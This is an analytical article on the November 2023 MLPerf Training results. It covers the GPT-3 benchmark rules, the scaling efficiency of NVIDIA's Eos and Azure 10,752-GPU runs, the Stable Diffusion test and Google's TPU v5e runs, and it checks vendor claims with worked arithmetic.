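# MLPerf Training v3.1 (November 2023): the 10,752-GPU runs on NVIDIA Eos and Microsoft Azure

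## What the benchmark measures and what its clock leaves out

In November 2023, NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer finished an industry test based on the language model GPT-3 in 3.92 minutes, using 10,752 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Microsoft's Azure cloud took 4.01 minutes with the same number of H100s. NVIDIA reported both results.

The test belongs to MLPerf Training, a suite of benchmarks that time how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. The suite dates from 2018 and is run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium of more than 125 companies, universities and other members. Organizations run the tests on their own machines and submit their logs and code for peer review, and MLCommons publishes the results in rounds. The consortium's executive director, Kanter (2023), announced version 3.1, the round with the Eos and Azure runs, on 8 November in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training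 and HPC on new benchmarks and results!* MLCommons counted more than 200 results from 19 organizations, and eleven submissions included the GPT-3 test.

### The GPT-3 test, step by step

The model has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, and largely follows its design. It is trained on C4, a cleaned collection of English web text with about 174 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Kanter's September 2023 slides, *MLPerf*. NVIDIA's *Acing the Test* mistakenly calls the data a portion of the full GPT-3 data set, which the benchmark does not use.

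Every submitter starts from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model and its optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). MLCommons made this checkpoint by training the model for 4,000 updates, each with 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 12.6 billion tokens in all.

Starting from the checkpoint, the submitter trains the model on more C4 text until its log perplexity on held-out text falls from about 2.78 to 2.69. Log perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token. A value of 2.78 is equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens, and 2.69 to choosing among about 15.

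The timed stretch covers roughly 1.3 billion tokens, which Kanter puts at 0.4% of the full training of GPT-3. He says a longer test would shut out most organizations. Neither Eos nor Azure produced a finished GPT-3 in four minutes. Microsoft's blog post announced that the model was "trained to completion" in that time, which is accurate only if "completion" means the benchmark's own target. In an article on the previous round, StatNano (2023) said that the systems did not train to completion, only to a point from which further training would lead there.

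During the run, the system checks the model's log perplexity after every 24,576 sequences, or about 50 million tokens. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who build the tests, explains the choice of interval. A run needs about 580,000 sequences to reach the target. Frequent checks take time away from training, but if checks are rare, a run that narrowly misses the target must train for longer before the next one. With 14 checks, a near miss would add 7% more training. The working group settled on 24, which reduces that penalty to 4% and puts the time spent checking at about 8% of the total. The score therefore moves in fairly coarse steps. One extra interval adds roughly ten seconds to a four-minute run, and Eos and Azure finished about five seconds apart.

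### When the clock runs

Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, set out the timing rules of the first rounds. The clock starts when the system first touches training or validation data. It stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. Feeding in the data and checking the quality both count. The following does not:

- System initialization, for example diagnostics on each server before the job starts. Its length depends on how administrators run the cluster and how busy it is.
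- Model creation, up to a limit of 20 minutes. Some software compiles the model into an optimized form before training begins.
- One-time reformatting of the data. Submitters may not use this stage to get ahead on processing that belongs to training itself.

The untimed allowance for model creation matters most when the score is very short. Mattson and colleagues defend it because compilation takes a trivial share of a long industrial run but would dominate the measured time when a large system finishes an MLPerf test in minutes. That argument is fair if the aim is to predict long runs. But the allowance was five times as long as Eos's score of 3.92 minutes, so the full run, including model creation, could have taken much longer than the score.

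The four minutes may not include the time spent loading the checkpoint. Microsoft gives the checkpoint's size as 2.4 terabytes, which is a lot to distribute over 1,344 virtual machines. Mattson and colleagues do not list checkpoints among their exclusions, but under their rule the clock starts when the system first touches the data, not the model's weights.

### Repeated runs and the closed division

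Two runs with identical settings can need different amounts of training because the order of examples is random and rounding depends on the order of additions. For most tests, MLCommons therefore asks for five or ten runs, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. The GPT-3 test is too expensive to run that often, so submitters run it three times and MLCommons takes the median, according to its *About MLPerf Training*. On its results page, *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons estimates the remaining variation at very roughly 5% either way for tests other than imaging. It also adjusts any result that reached the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference implementation needed with the same settings.

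Results fall into two divisions. The closed division allows direct comparison of hardware and software, so submitters must use the same model and optimizer as the reference and process the data in an equivalent way. They may rewrite the code, choose the number format and decide how to divide the work among accelerators (chips, such as the H100, built for neural-network arithmetic). In the open division, submitters must keep the data set and the quality target but may change almost everything else.

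The closed division also restricts hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. For the GPT-3 test and its successor, MLCommons forbids searching for better values because only the richest submitters could afford the search. Most values are fixed, and a few come from a formula based on the global batch size, the number of training examples the whole system processes before each update.

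These labels affect how two scores can be compared. In its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, MLCommons permits comparisons only between results from the same benchmark in compatible versions, and asks authors to state any difference in division or chip count. Recent rounds have no GPT-3 scores because MLCommons (2025) replaced the test with one based on Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B.

### Scaling efficiency

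A fast time on a very large system raises an obvious question: how much did the extra accelerators help? Scaling efficiency gives the answer as a percentage. If N1 accelerators take time T1 and a larger number N2 take time T2, then

E = (T1 / T2) / (N2 / N1)

The first bracket is the speedup, and the second is the factor by which the number of accelerators grew. Suppose 1,000 accelerators finish a job in 30 minutes and 3,000 finish it in 12. The speedup is 2.5, the number of accelerators grew by a factor of 3, and E is 83%. With linear scaling, E would be 100% and the larger system would finish in 10 minutes.

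The formula is useful because submitters use the term "near-linear" generously. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of submitters' own statements from the June 2026 round, the cloud company CoreWeave applies the term to a test that took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. E is 69% from the smallest system to the largest, but 90% for the first doubling and 76% for the second, so it also depends on which system is the baseline. E isolates the effect of scale only if nothing but the number of accelerators changes between the two runs. If the software also improved, E includes that improvement.

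All of this concerns strong scaling, which means using more accelerators to finish a fixed job sooner. MLPerf's time to train is a measure of that kind. Weak scaling means enlarging the job in step with the number of accelerators and checking that the speed per accelerator holds. It is normally easier, because each accelerator keeps the same amount of work, whereas under strong scaling its share shrinks and the time spent on communication weighs more. (The term is not entirely stable. A draft rulebook for scientific benchmarks by MLCommons (2021) uses "weak scaling" for training many separate models at once.)

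### Three ways to divide the work

The GPT-3 model is too big for one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, but the model's parameters alone take about 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and the optimizer state needs more. Kanter gives 64 accelerators as the minimum for the test and says submitters need data, tensor and pipeline parallelism for good performance.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples in the global batch. The groups then average their gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters, and every copy makes the same update. This communication happens mainly at the end of each update, but it involves the whole system.

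Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer. Each accelerator holds a slice of the layer's large matrices and computes part of the output, and the accelerators must combine these parts before the calculation can continue. They do this in every layer, many times per update, so engineers usually limit tensor parallelism to accelerators with very fast direct links.

Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of consecutive layers to different accelerators, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next. To reduce idle time, engineers split each batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. Some accelerators still sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains, and this idle time takes up a larger share of each update when there are fewer pieces.

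The three methods can be combined, and their accelerator counts multiply. Splitting each layer 8 ways and the 96 layers into 8 groups of 12 would spread one copy of the model over 64 accelerators. Adding more copies would then bring the total into the thousands. But the copies share a single global batch, so each copy eventually has too little work, and the easy remedy is a larger batch.

### What a larger batch costs

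Time to train equals the number of examples the model needs to reach the target divided by the number the system processes per second.

Larger global batches usually increase throughput, since each accelerator does more work between rounds of communication. A benchmark of speed alone would therefore be easy to game. Dell Technologies, a regular submitter, points out that raising the batch size inflates throughput. But the model may then need more examples. Averaging over a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the gain in accuracy diminishes as the batch grows, and the model gets fewer updates from the same amount of data.

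The reference runs for the Llama 3.1 405B test show the size of the effect. The batch sizes and example counts below come from MLCommons, and the number of updates is the example count divided by the batch size.

| Global batch size | Examples needed to reach the target | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 313,344 | 272 |
| 2,304 | 368,640 | 160 |
| 4,608 | 488,448 | 106 |

Quadrupling the batch raised the number of examples needed by 56%. A system with four times the accelerators that used the larger batch and processed exactly four times as many examples per second would therefore finish only about 2.6 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 64%, even though its hardware scaled perfectly. The increase varies by model. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed about 64 passes through its data at a batch size of 4,000 and more than 80 at 16,000. For the language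 model BERT, raising the batch size from 256 to 448 made no real difference in MLCommons' reference runs, while a batch size of 16,384 more than doubled the number of examples needed.

In the open division in June 2026, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) ran the Llama 3.1 405B test on a single rack of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. In MLCommons' supplemental discussion, HPE reports a baseline time of 475 minutes. It first cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up to 150 steps. The warm-up is the opening phase, in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value, and a long one can take up much of a run that lasts only a few hundred updates. HPE then also reduced the global batch size, which cut the time to 50 minutes.

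HPE attributes this nearly tenfold gain to the choice of hyperparameters on the same rack. A small system can use a small batch, but one with 10,752 GPUs has far less room to shrink its batch, because every copy of the model must get some of the examples at each update.

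## The Eos and Azure runs, and how close to linear they were

Eos and the Azure system each had 1,344 machines with eight H100s. Inside a machine, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second according to NVIDIA. Between machines, they use Quantum-2 InfiniBand, a network also made by NVIDIA, which Microsoft says runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. The NVLink figure is the total for both directions, so each direction gets 450 gigabytes per second, about nine times the InfiniBand speed. Tensor parallelism therefore normally stays within one machine.

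The software was NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for training language models, and Transformer Engine, a library that handles FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. NVIDIA had used FP8 for this test in June 2023, choosing layer by layer where to apply it. Its November post names the same libraries but not the format, though the speed leaves little doubt that it was FP8. *NeMo GPT3 175B Pretrain 25.04 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), NVIDIA's public recipe for training a model of the same size, lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in FP8 and 989 in a 16-bit format. NVIDIA reports 797 TFLOPS per GPU for its smaller November systems, which would be 81% of the 16-bit peak, while its 16-bit recipe reaches only about 54%.

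### Azure's 2% and the size of Eos

On Eos, the training software ran directly on the servers ("bare metal"). On Azure it ran in virtual machines, which add a layer of software between the program and the hardware so that a cloud provider can rent the hardware out flexibly. Azure took 2% longer, which Microsoft presents as a small slowdown caused by virtualization. But MLCommons estimates that most scores ordinarily vary by very roughly 5% either way, so virtualization may have caused no slowdown, or one somewhat larger than 2%. Microsoft also compared virtual machines with bare-metal servers for running a trained language model, and measured between 0.99 and 1.05 times the bare-metal speed. That virtual machines sometimes ran 5% faster than bare metal is another sign that differences of this size are mostly noise.

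NVIDIA emphasizes that two separate systems of this size produced similar results. This is good evidence that the four-minute result did not depend on anything peculiar to one data center, but weaker evidence that another team could repeat it alone, because NVIDIA supplied the chips, network and software for both systems and submitted the Azure result jointly with Microsoft. MLCommons (2023) lists "Azure+NVIDIA" among the submitters.

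NVIDIA has elsewhere given the size of Eos as 4,608 H100s, less than half the 10,752 in the benchmark entry. The company's posts on the November round do not mention the smaller figure. The difference remains unexplained, though NVIDIA may have used the name for different groups of machines at different times. It does not cast doubt on the score, since MLCommons also describes the largest system in the round as having more than 10,000 accelerators.

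### Layout and batch size

Neither company's announcement gives the parallelism layout or global batch size of its run, which are part of the configurations behind entries 3.1-2007 (Eos) and 3.1-2002 (Azure). But some limits on these settings follow from arithmetic.

NVIDIA's 2025 recipe splits each layer 4 ways and the 96 layers into 8 groups, so one copy of the model occupies 32 GPUs. Each copy processes 64 sequences per update, whatever the size of the system. On 10,752 GPUs, this layout would give 336 copies and a global batch of 21,504 sequences, 14 times the 1,536 that MLCommons used to prepare the starting checkpoint. The benchmark needs only about 580,000 sequences in total, so the model would get 27 updates. That is far too few for a sensible run to the target, so the submitters must have given each copy far fewer sequences per update.

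How much less is uncertain. The batch was probably not exactly 1,536. The GPU count, 10,752, is divisible by 7, but neither the model's 96 layers nor the reference batch is, so the submitters would have needed a batch size that was a multiple of 7 to share it equally among the copies of the model. For example, a batch of 2,688 would give each of 336 copies eight sequences, and the run would take about 216 updates, roughly one per second.

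### NVIDIA's figure of 93%

*Acing the Test* compares Eos with NVIDIA's previous record of 10.9 minutes, set in June 2023 with 3,584 H100s. Eos had three times as many GPUs and was 2.8 times as fast, so the scaling efficiency was 93%.

The calculation is correct, but more than the number of GPUs changed between June and November. NVIDIA wrote at the time that the June record came from a cluster that the startup Inflection AI had helped develop and CoreWeave operated, not from Eos. The change of cluster probably matters little, because in June NVIDIA also ran the test with 768 GPUs on both CoreWeave's cluster and a forerunner of Eos, and the times were nearly identical.

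The software matters more, because NVIDIA improved it between the rounds. Its November systems with 512 and 768 GPUs finished about 10% faster than systems of the same size had in June. If NVIDIA had run the November software on 3,584 GPUs, the baseline would have been faster and the gain from tripling the system would have been smaller. Removing a 10% speed gain from the 93% leaves about 84%. NVIDIA does credit the 93% "in part to software optimizations", but a reader who takes the figure as a property of the hardware and network will still be misled.

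The same method gives an implausible scaling efficiency of 107% for NVIDIA's June 2024 run. That run took 3.4 minutes on 11,616 H100s, which was 15% faster than Eos in November 2023 with 8% more GPUs. Adding GPUs to a fixed job of this kind does not normally make each one more productive, so the result probably reflects better software.

### Comparisons within one round

A fairer test compares systems of different sizes in the same round. NVIDIA submitted a result on 4,096 H100s in November, and its post describes the scaling from there to 10,752 GPUs as "near-linear". The post gives the 4,096-GPU result as nearly 28% faster than the June record of 10.9 minutes, with 14% more GPUs. Dividing 10.9 minutes by 1.28 gives about 8.5 minutes. Eos was therefore 2.17 times as fast as the 4,096-GPU system with 2.63 times as many GPUs, a scaling efficiency of 83%.

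The 512-GPU system allows a comparison over a wider range of GPU counts. It took 64.3 minutes in June, so a 10% improvement implies about 58 minutes in November. In the table, times marked "about" are derived from NVIDIA's ratios and are not official scores. NVIDIA published only the 93% figure and an 89% figure for the step from 768 to 3,584 GPUs. The 89% is slightly higher than the rounded times give.

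| Round | GPUs | Minutes | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 512 to 768 | 64.3 to 44.8 | 96% |
| June 2023 | 768 to 3,584 | 44.8 to 10.9 | 88% |
| June to November 2023 | 3,584 to 10,752 | 10.9 to 3.92 | 93% |
| November 2023 | 512 to 4,096 | about 58 to about 8.5 | 85% |
| November 2023 | 4,096 to 10,752 | about 8.5 to 3.92 | 83% |
| November 2023 | 512 to 10,752 | about 58 to 3.92 | 70% |

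Scaling efficiency fell faster at higher GPU counts. Going from 512 to 4,096 GPUs, an eightfold increase, the speedup fell 15% short of ideal. Going from 4,096 to 10,752, it fell 17% short, even though the increase was only 2.6-fold.

Throughput gives a rough check on the last row. By NVIDIA's formula, training on one sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 2.2 quadrillion operations. If the Eos run covered between 1.2 and 1.3 billion tokens, each GPU averaged about 510 to 550 TFLOPS over the 3.92 minutes, or about two thirds of the 797 TFLOPS that NVIDIA reports for the smaller systems. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into calculations the model requires, drops from 40% to about 27%. The two-thirds figure is a little lower than the 70% calculated from the times, probably because the Eos estimate includes the pauses for quality checks, which the 797 may leave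 out.

These percentages are approximate, because variation of about 5% in each score can move an efficiency by several points. The 83% could plausibly be 78% or 88%. The 70% is less sensitive in one respect, because the loss it measures is much larger than the noise.

Because scaling was less than linear, the Eos run used about 700 GPU-hours, about 40% more than the roughly 495 used for the same job on 512 GPUs. It finished 54 minutes sooner.

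### Where the speed went

Eos would have finished in 3.24 minutes if it had scaled linearly from 4,096 GPUs, but it took about 40 seconds longer. Dividing that time exactly among its causes would require a profile of the run, but most of the causes arise because the global batch cannot grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, which leaves each GPU with less work per update.

Communication is the most direct example. At each update, a copy of the model exchanges the same volume of gradients whether it has processed 64 sequences or eight, because that volume depends on the number of parameters. With eight sequences, the GPUs do only an eighth as much arithmetic for the same amount of communication, and have less opportunity to carry out the exchange in the background while they calculate. NVIDIA's June 2024 post similarly says that in smaller runs, arithmetic can take up a much greater part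 of each step than communication does.

Pipeline idle time grows for the same reason. Suppose a pipeline has p groups of layers and receives m pieces of the batch per update. In a standard schedule, filling and draining the pipeline adds idle time equal to

(p − 1) / m

of the useful time. With 8 groups and 64 pieces the addition is 11%. With only eight pieces it is 88%. Engineers reduce this by giving each GPU several short, separate stretches of layers instead of one long one, so that work reaches every GPU sooner. If each GPU holds six such stretches, the additions fall to about 2% and 15%, at the cost of more communication. The second figure is still large, and a submitter can lower it only by changing the layout or raising the batch size.

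The ordinary processors (CPUs) that send instructions to the GPUs can also slow a run. When each GPU has little to calculate, it can finish before its next instruction arrives. NVIDIA says this overhead becomes more pronounced at several thousand GPUs. CUDA Graphs reduces it by letting a CPU launch many GPU operations with a single instruction, but NVIDIA didn't use the feature for a language-model submission until June 2024, after the Eos run. A small delay in one copy of the model also holds up the others, because all the copies must synchronize at every update.

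A larger batch eases all of these problems but can increase the number of training examples needed. The 83% therefore reflects both slower processing per GPU and any extra training that a larger batch required. Separating the two effects would require the batch sizes of the 4,096-GPU and 10,752-GPU runs.

Tests that let the batch grow show how much the constraint on batch size matters. In NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the batch grows in step with the system, and going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs preserves 94% of the speed per GPU in FP8 and 98% in the 16-bit format. The larger loss in FP8 makes sense because when arithmetic is faster, communication takes up a larger share of the time.

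*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training trillion-parameter models, reports both kinds of measurement at about the size of Eos. With the batch fixed at 12,288 sequences, doubling the system from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs preserved 91.7% of the throughput per GPU. With one sequence per GPU, so that the batch grew with the system, tripling it from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs preserved 98.2%. The model and software differ from those in the Eos run, and neither figure accounts for extra examples. But throughput per GPU fell more with the fixed batch, as expected, even though that batch was several times larger than would be comfortable in the GPT-3 test.

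### The case for "near-linear"

NVIDIA has a reasonable defense, because customers buy GPUs and software together. Someone who tripled a June system and installed the November software would have seen a speedup of about 2.8 times. The software also improved performance at every size for which NVIDIA gives a comparison. On 4,096 GPUs, speed per GPU was about 12% higher than on 3,584 in June, even though the system was larger.

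The 83% is respectable by the standards of the test, too. In a later round, Oracle ran the GPT-3 test on its cloud with 1,536 H100s in 19.69 minutes and with 3,072 in 12.09. That is an efficiency of 81% for a single doubling, at less than a third of the size of Eos, and Oracle described the result as showing "linear scalability". Eos lost slightly less over a larger increase and from a much higher starting point. (Differences in configuration may explain some of this.)

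Still, "near-linear" is a generous description of 83% efficiency, and it does not fit the 70% measured from 512 GPUs. Better software made both the 512-GPU and the largest runs faster over the following year, but the relative loss between them was about as large as before. By June 2024, NVIDIA had raised throughput on 512 GPUs to 904 TFLOPS per GPU, a gain of 27% in a year. The same calculation for its 11,616-GPU result gives an efficiency of about 66%.

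### The eight-day projection

NVIDIA also estimated that, at the pace of the 3.92-minute run, Eos would complete a full training run of 3.7 trillion tokens in eight days. In its technical post, the company treats that as the right amount of data for a model of this size, citing *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 study of how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data.

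The estimated time to train on 3.7 trillion tokens depends on how many tokens the short run covered. *Acing the Test* says one billion, which would mean 3,700 runs of 3.92 minutes, or 10.1 days. Eight days is about 2,940 runs, so each would have to cover about 1.26 billion tokens.

The benchmark's documents support the larger number. MLCommons' estimate of 580,000 sequences comes to 1.19 billion tokens, which gives a projection of 8.5 days. Kanter's slides give roughly 1.3 billion tokens, or 7.7 days. "One billion" was evidently a loose rounding in a post for general readers, and eight days is a fair extrapolation of the score.

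The eight days are the time to train on 3.7 trillion tokens, though *Acing the Test* describes them as the time to train on the full GPT-3 data set. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far fewer tokens. The Decoder puts the number at 300 to 500 billion, which would take Eos between 16 and 26 hours at the benchmark's pace.

*Acing the Test* adds that Eos would be 73 times as fast as an earlier system with 512 A100s, the NVIDIA generation before the H100. Eos has 21 times as many GPUs, so the newer chip and better software would make each GPU about 3.5 times as fast, after losses from scale.

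The projection is too conservative in one respect, because it assumes the same small amount of work per GPU as the benchmark, while a run of trillions of tokens can use larger batches. At the FP8 speed per GPU that NVIDIA's 2025 recipe reaches on 2,048 H100s, a system with 10,752 would process 3.7 trillion tokens in 5.8 days if it ran without interruption and scaling up did not slow each GPU further.

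## The Stable Diffusion test and Google's TPU v5e runs

The November 2023 round also introduced a test using Stable Diffusion v2, a Stability AI model that generates images from text prompts. MLCommons added it because image generation had become popular. GPT-3 is large enough to keep thousands of GPUs reasonably busy, but Stable Diffusion v2 is about 200 times smaller, and extra GPUs helped far less with it. Only Dell, Intel and NVIDIA submitted results for the new test, according to Kanter.

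### How the model learns to remove noise

Stable Diffusion learns from pictures with captions. An encoder compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the training software mixes a random amount of noise into the grid. A neural network called a U-Net receives the noisy grid and an encoded version of the caption, and in effect estimates the noise. The software compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the U-Net to reduce the error. Once trained, the U-Net can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, leaving a picture that fits the prompt.

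Training updates only the U-Net. The image and text encoders stay fixed, as Databricks, a data and AI company, explains in an account of training the same model. A fixed encoder always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can run the encoders once and store the results. NVIDIA's implementation guide, *Stable Diffusion v2*, describes such a shortcut.

According to Dell Technologies (2023), the test is to train a U-Net with about 865 million parameters on about 6.5 million captioned images from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image and text pairs. To check quality, the system generates images for 30,000 captions from COCO 2014, a collection of captioned photographs. The images must have an FID of 90 or lower and a CLIP score of 0.15 or higher.

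FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the generated images differ, as a group, from real ones. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features. If μ is the average of those features and Σ their covariance (how they vary together), with r for real images and g for generated ones, then

FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better, and two groups with the same averages and covariances score 0. A model could do well on FID with realistic pictures that ignore the captions, so the test also uses CLIP, a network that encodes images and text in the same space. The CLIP score measures how closely each image's code matches its caption's.

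An FID of 90 is a lenient target. The best text-to-image models of 2022 scored around 10 on COCO, so this test, like the GPT-3 one, covers only part of training.

The GPT-3 test counts time spent on quality checks toward the score, but the Stable Diffusion test excludes it because generating 30,000 images is so slow. According to NVIDIA's guide, the system saves a checkpoint at set intervals, for example every 512,000 training examples, and evaluates the checkpoints after training ends.

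### Sixteen times the GPUs, four times the speed

Dell submitted the only result on eight GPUs, and NVIDIA reported times for two larger systems. All three used H100s.

| GPUs | Submitter | Minutes | GPU-hours | Scaling efficiency from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Dell | 46.7 | 6.2 | – |
| 64 | NVIDIA | 10.02 | 10.7 | 58% |
| 1,024 | NVIDIA | 2.47 | 42.2 | 25% |

Going from 64 to 1,024 GPUs, a 16-fold increase, made Stable Diffusion training 4.1 times as fast. This saved seven and a half minutes but used almost four times as many GPU-hours. On the GPT-3 test, NVIDIA kept about 70% efficiency over a larger increase, from 512 to 10,752 GPUs. The 58% efficiency for Stable Diffusion from 8 to 64 GPUs is less reliable, because Dell and NVIDIA ran different systems and may have tuned them differently. Dell writes that the results show "strong scaling is achievable with less scaling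 loss", which is hard to reconcile with an efficiency of 15% from 8 to 1,024 GPUs.

The Decoder observes that training the diffusion model scales less efficiently than training large language models. The model's size probably explains more of the gap than the diffusion method does. A model with 865 million parameters fits on one H100, so the natural way to use more GPUs is data parallelism. On 1,024 GPUs, that means either very little work for each GPU or a very large batch, with the same drawbacks as in the GPT-3 test. Perfect scaling from Dell's result would have cut the job to 22 seconds, so even a small fixed overhead would noticeably reduce efficiency.

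NVIDIA ran into a similar limit with OpenFold, a model that predicts protein structures, in MLCommons' separate suite for scientific computing. Larger batches reduce OpenFold's accuracy, which limits data parallelism. Engineers can instead split the work on each protein among several GPUs, but at first four GPUs ran only 1.7 times as fast as one, and eight were no faster than four. NVIDIA had to rewrite parts of the software to benefit from eight.

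### Where NVIDIA found speed

NVIDIA lists several software changes behind its Stable Diffusion times and gives a measured gain for most of them. The largest gain, 21%, came from FlashAttention-2, a faster way to compute attention. Attention relates each part of the image to the other parts and to the words of the caption. A simple implementation writes a large table of these comparisons to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention-2 works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the much faster memory on the chip.

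A change in data layout brought another 14%. The network stores many values, called channels, for each position in the image. Some of its operations run faster when all the channels for a position are next to each other in memory. But a step called GroupNorm, which rescales the values, required a different order. NVIDIA added a version of GroupNorm that works with the faster layout, so the software doesn't have to keep rearranging the data.

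The third change matters most on large systems. At several points in each update, the CPU stopped to wait for the GPU, which could then run out of instructions. NVIDIA removed several of these waits and gained 11%. The delays also varied from machine to machine, so removing them helped keep the GPUs synchronized. CUDA Graphs, which NVIDIA did not yet use for GPT-3, reduced the same overhead and added 4%.

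In November 2025, after two years, MLCommons replaced the test with one based on Flux.1, a text-to-image model with 11.9 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the U-Net. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, it did so because image models had adopted the transformer, the architecture behind language models, and had grown roughly tenfold. A larger model gives each GPU more arithmetic per example, so Flux.1 should make better use of big systems.

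### Google's official entry

On 8 November, the day of the MLPerf results, Google announced two easily confused achievements with its TPU v5e chip: an official, closed-division result on the GPT-3 test and a much larger training job outside MLPerf.

Google presented the official result mainly as a price comparison. In *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer credit the TPU v5e with 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the previous generation, the TPU v4, but do not give the time to train or the number of chips. According to AIPressRoom's *Cloud TPU v5e is generally available*, a partial repost of Google's announcement, Google divided the tokens each chip processed per second by the chip's hourly list price, $1.20 for the v5e and $3.22 for the v4.

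The entire gain comes from the difference in price. The v4 cost 2.68 times as much per hour, so a 2.3-fold advantage in performance per dollar means that each v5e ran at about 86% of the speed of a v4. The v5e may still be a good deal for customers, but Google sets both prices and could have changed the result by price alone. Google also acknowledges in its footnotes that performance per dollar is not an MLPerf metric and that MLCommons did not verify the v4 figures.

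The same post introduced the faster TPU v5p, at $4.20 an hour. By Google's internal measurements, it trains large language models 2.8 times as fast as the v4 and more than three times as fast as the v5e. Its performance per dollar is 2.1 times that of the v4, slightly below that of the v5e.

### The 50,944-chip run

Until 2023, a TPU training job had to fit on one "slice", a set of directly linked chips. For the TPU v4, the limit was 3,072 chips, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google's Multislice software removed the limit by letting a job run across several slices over the ordinary data-center network. To demonstrate it, Google trained language models on 50,944 TPU v5e chips, in 199 pods of 256. In *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job*, Anantharaman (2023) called it the largest publicly disclosed job of its kind by number of chips.

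The models had 16, 32, 64 or 128 billion parameters. Each pod held a complete copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism across pods, so the pods exchanged only gradients over the data-center network. Inside a pod, Google used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest of a layer's parameters from the other chips when it needs them. Google added tensor parallelism for the 128-billion-parameter model.

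This layout suits the network because the links inside the pods had a combined capacity of 73,400 terabits per second, 58 times the 1,270 terabits per second available between pods. It also suits the memory because each TPU v5e has 16 gigabytes, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5e*, while the parameters and optimizer state of the largest model take up about 1.5 terabytes, or 6 gigabytes per chip when spread over 256 chips.

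On a single pod, Google reached a model FLOPs utilization of up to 66.86% in BF16, a 16-bit format. The v5e's BF16 peak is 197 trillion operations per second, so each chip sustained up to about 132 trillion. On all 199 pods, Google reported 5.32 exa-operations (billion billion operations) per second in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. That is about 104 trillion per chip, or 27% of the cluster's INT8 peak of 20 exa-operations per second.

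Each chip therefore did less work per second in the large INT8 run than in the small BF16 one, even though INT8 normally made training 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. If both figures came from the same model, the full cluster kept only 57% to 66% of a single pod's speed per chip. But they may have come from different models, because 66.86% was the best result across several model sizes. Anantharaman describes the scaling as "excellent", but also says that Google had done limited software optimization and was still working on performance at large scale.

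Google's cluster had about as much computing power as Eos, though it used many more chips. Its 16-bit peak was 10 exaFLOPS, compared with 10.6 for 10,752 H100s. Google's run sustained 5.32 exa-operations per second, and Eos sustained about 5.5 to 5.9 during the GPT-3 test.

### Loading a checkpoint in 16 seconds

Anantharaman describes problems that appear only at this size. Reading training data from storage began to slow the job at 64 pods, so Google had a subset of the machines load the data. Start-up time also grew almost in proportion to the number of chips.

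Checkpoints were the clearest case. For each parameter, the optimizer state consists of three numbers of four bytes, so a checkpoint of the 128-billion-parameter model takes up

128 billion × 12 bytes = 1.536 terabytes

By default, each pod read the whole checkpoint from storage, which comes to about 300 terabytes for 199 pods. The connection to storage carried one terabit (an eighth of a terabyte) per second, so loading would take about 40 minutes.

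Google changed the software so that one pod reads the checkpoint and sends it to the others. The single read takes 1.536 terabytes ÷ 0.125 terabytes per second, or about 12 seconds. For the transfer, Google assumes that each pod moves twice the checkpoint's size over the data-center network. A pod has 64 machines with 100 gigabits per second each, a total of 0.8 terabytes per second, so moving 3.07 terabytes takes about 4 seconds. The whole process takes about 16 seconds, 150 times faster than before.

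Both totals are calculations, and Anantharaman qualifies the 16 seconds with "in principle", but the arithmetic is sound. The original checkpoint loading time of 40 minutes is ten times as long as Eos's entire GPT-3 run.

### No quality target

Google measured how fast its cluster processed tokens, but not how long training took to reach a set quality. Two features of the run make this omission serious.

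The first is INT8, for which Anantharaman reports a "convergence gap" compared with 16-bit training, smaller than the loss from converting a finished 16-bit model to INT8. A small gap is acceptable if training is faster, but in a test with a quality target, any extra steps needed to close it would add to the system's measured time.

The batch size is the larger concern. With fully sharded data parallelism, each chip normally processes at least one sequence, so the global batch would have been at least 50,944 sequences. The whole GPT-3 test needs about 580,000 sequences, enough for only 11 updates at that size, so Google's cluster could not sensibly have run the test with this layout, whatever its throughput. The run does convincingly show that the software could coordinate 50,944 chips on one job.

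### Speed per chip and per dollar

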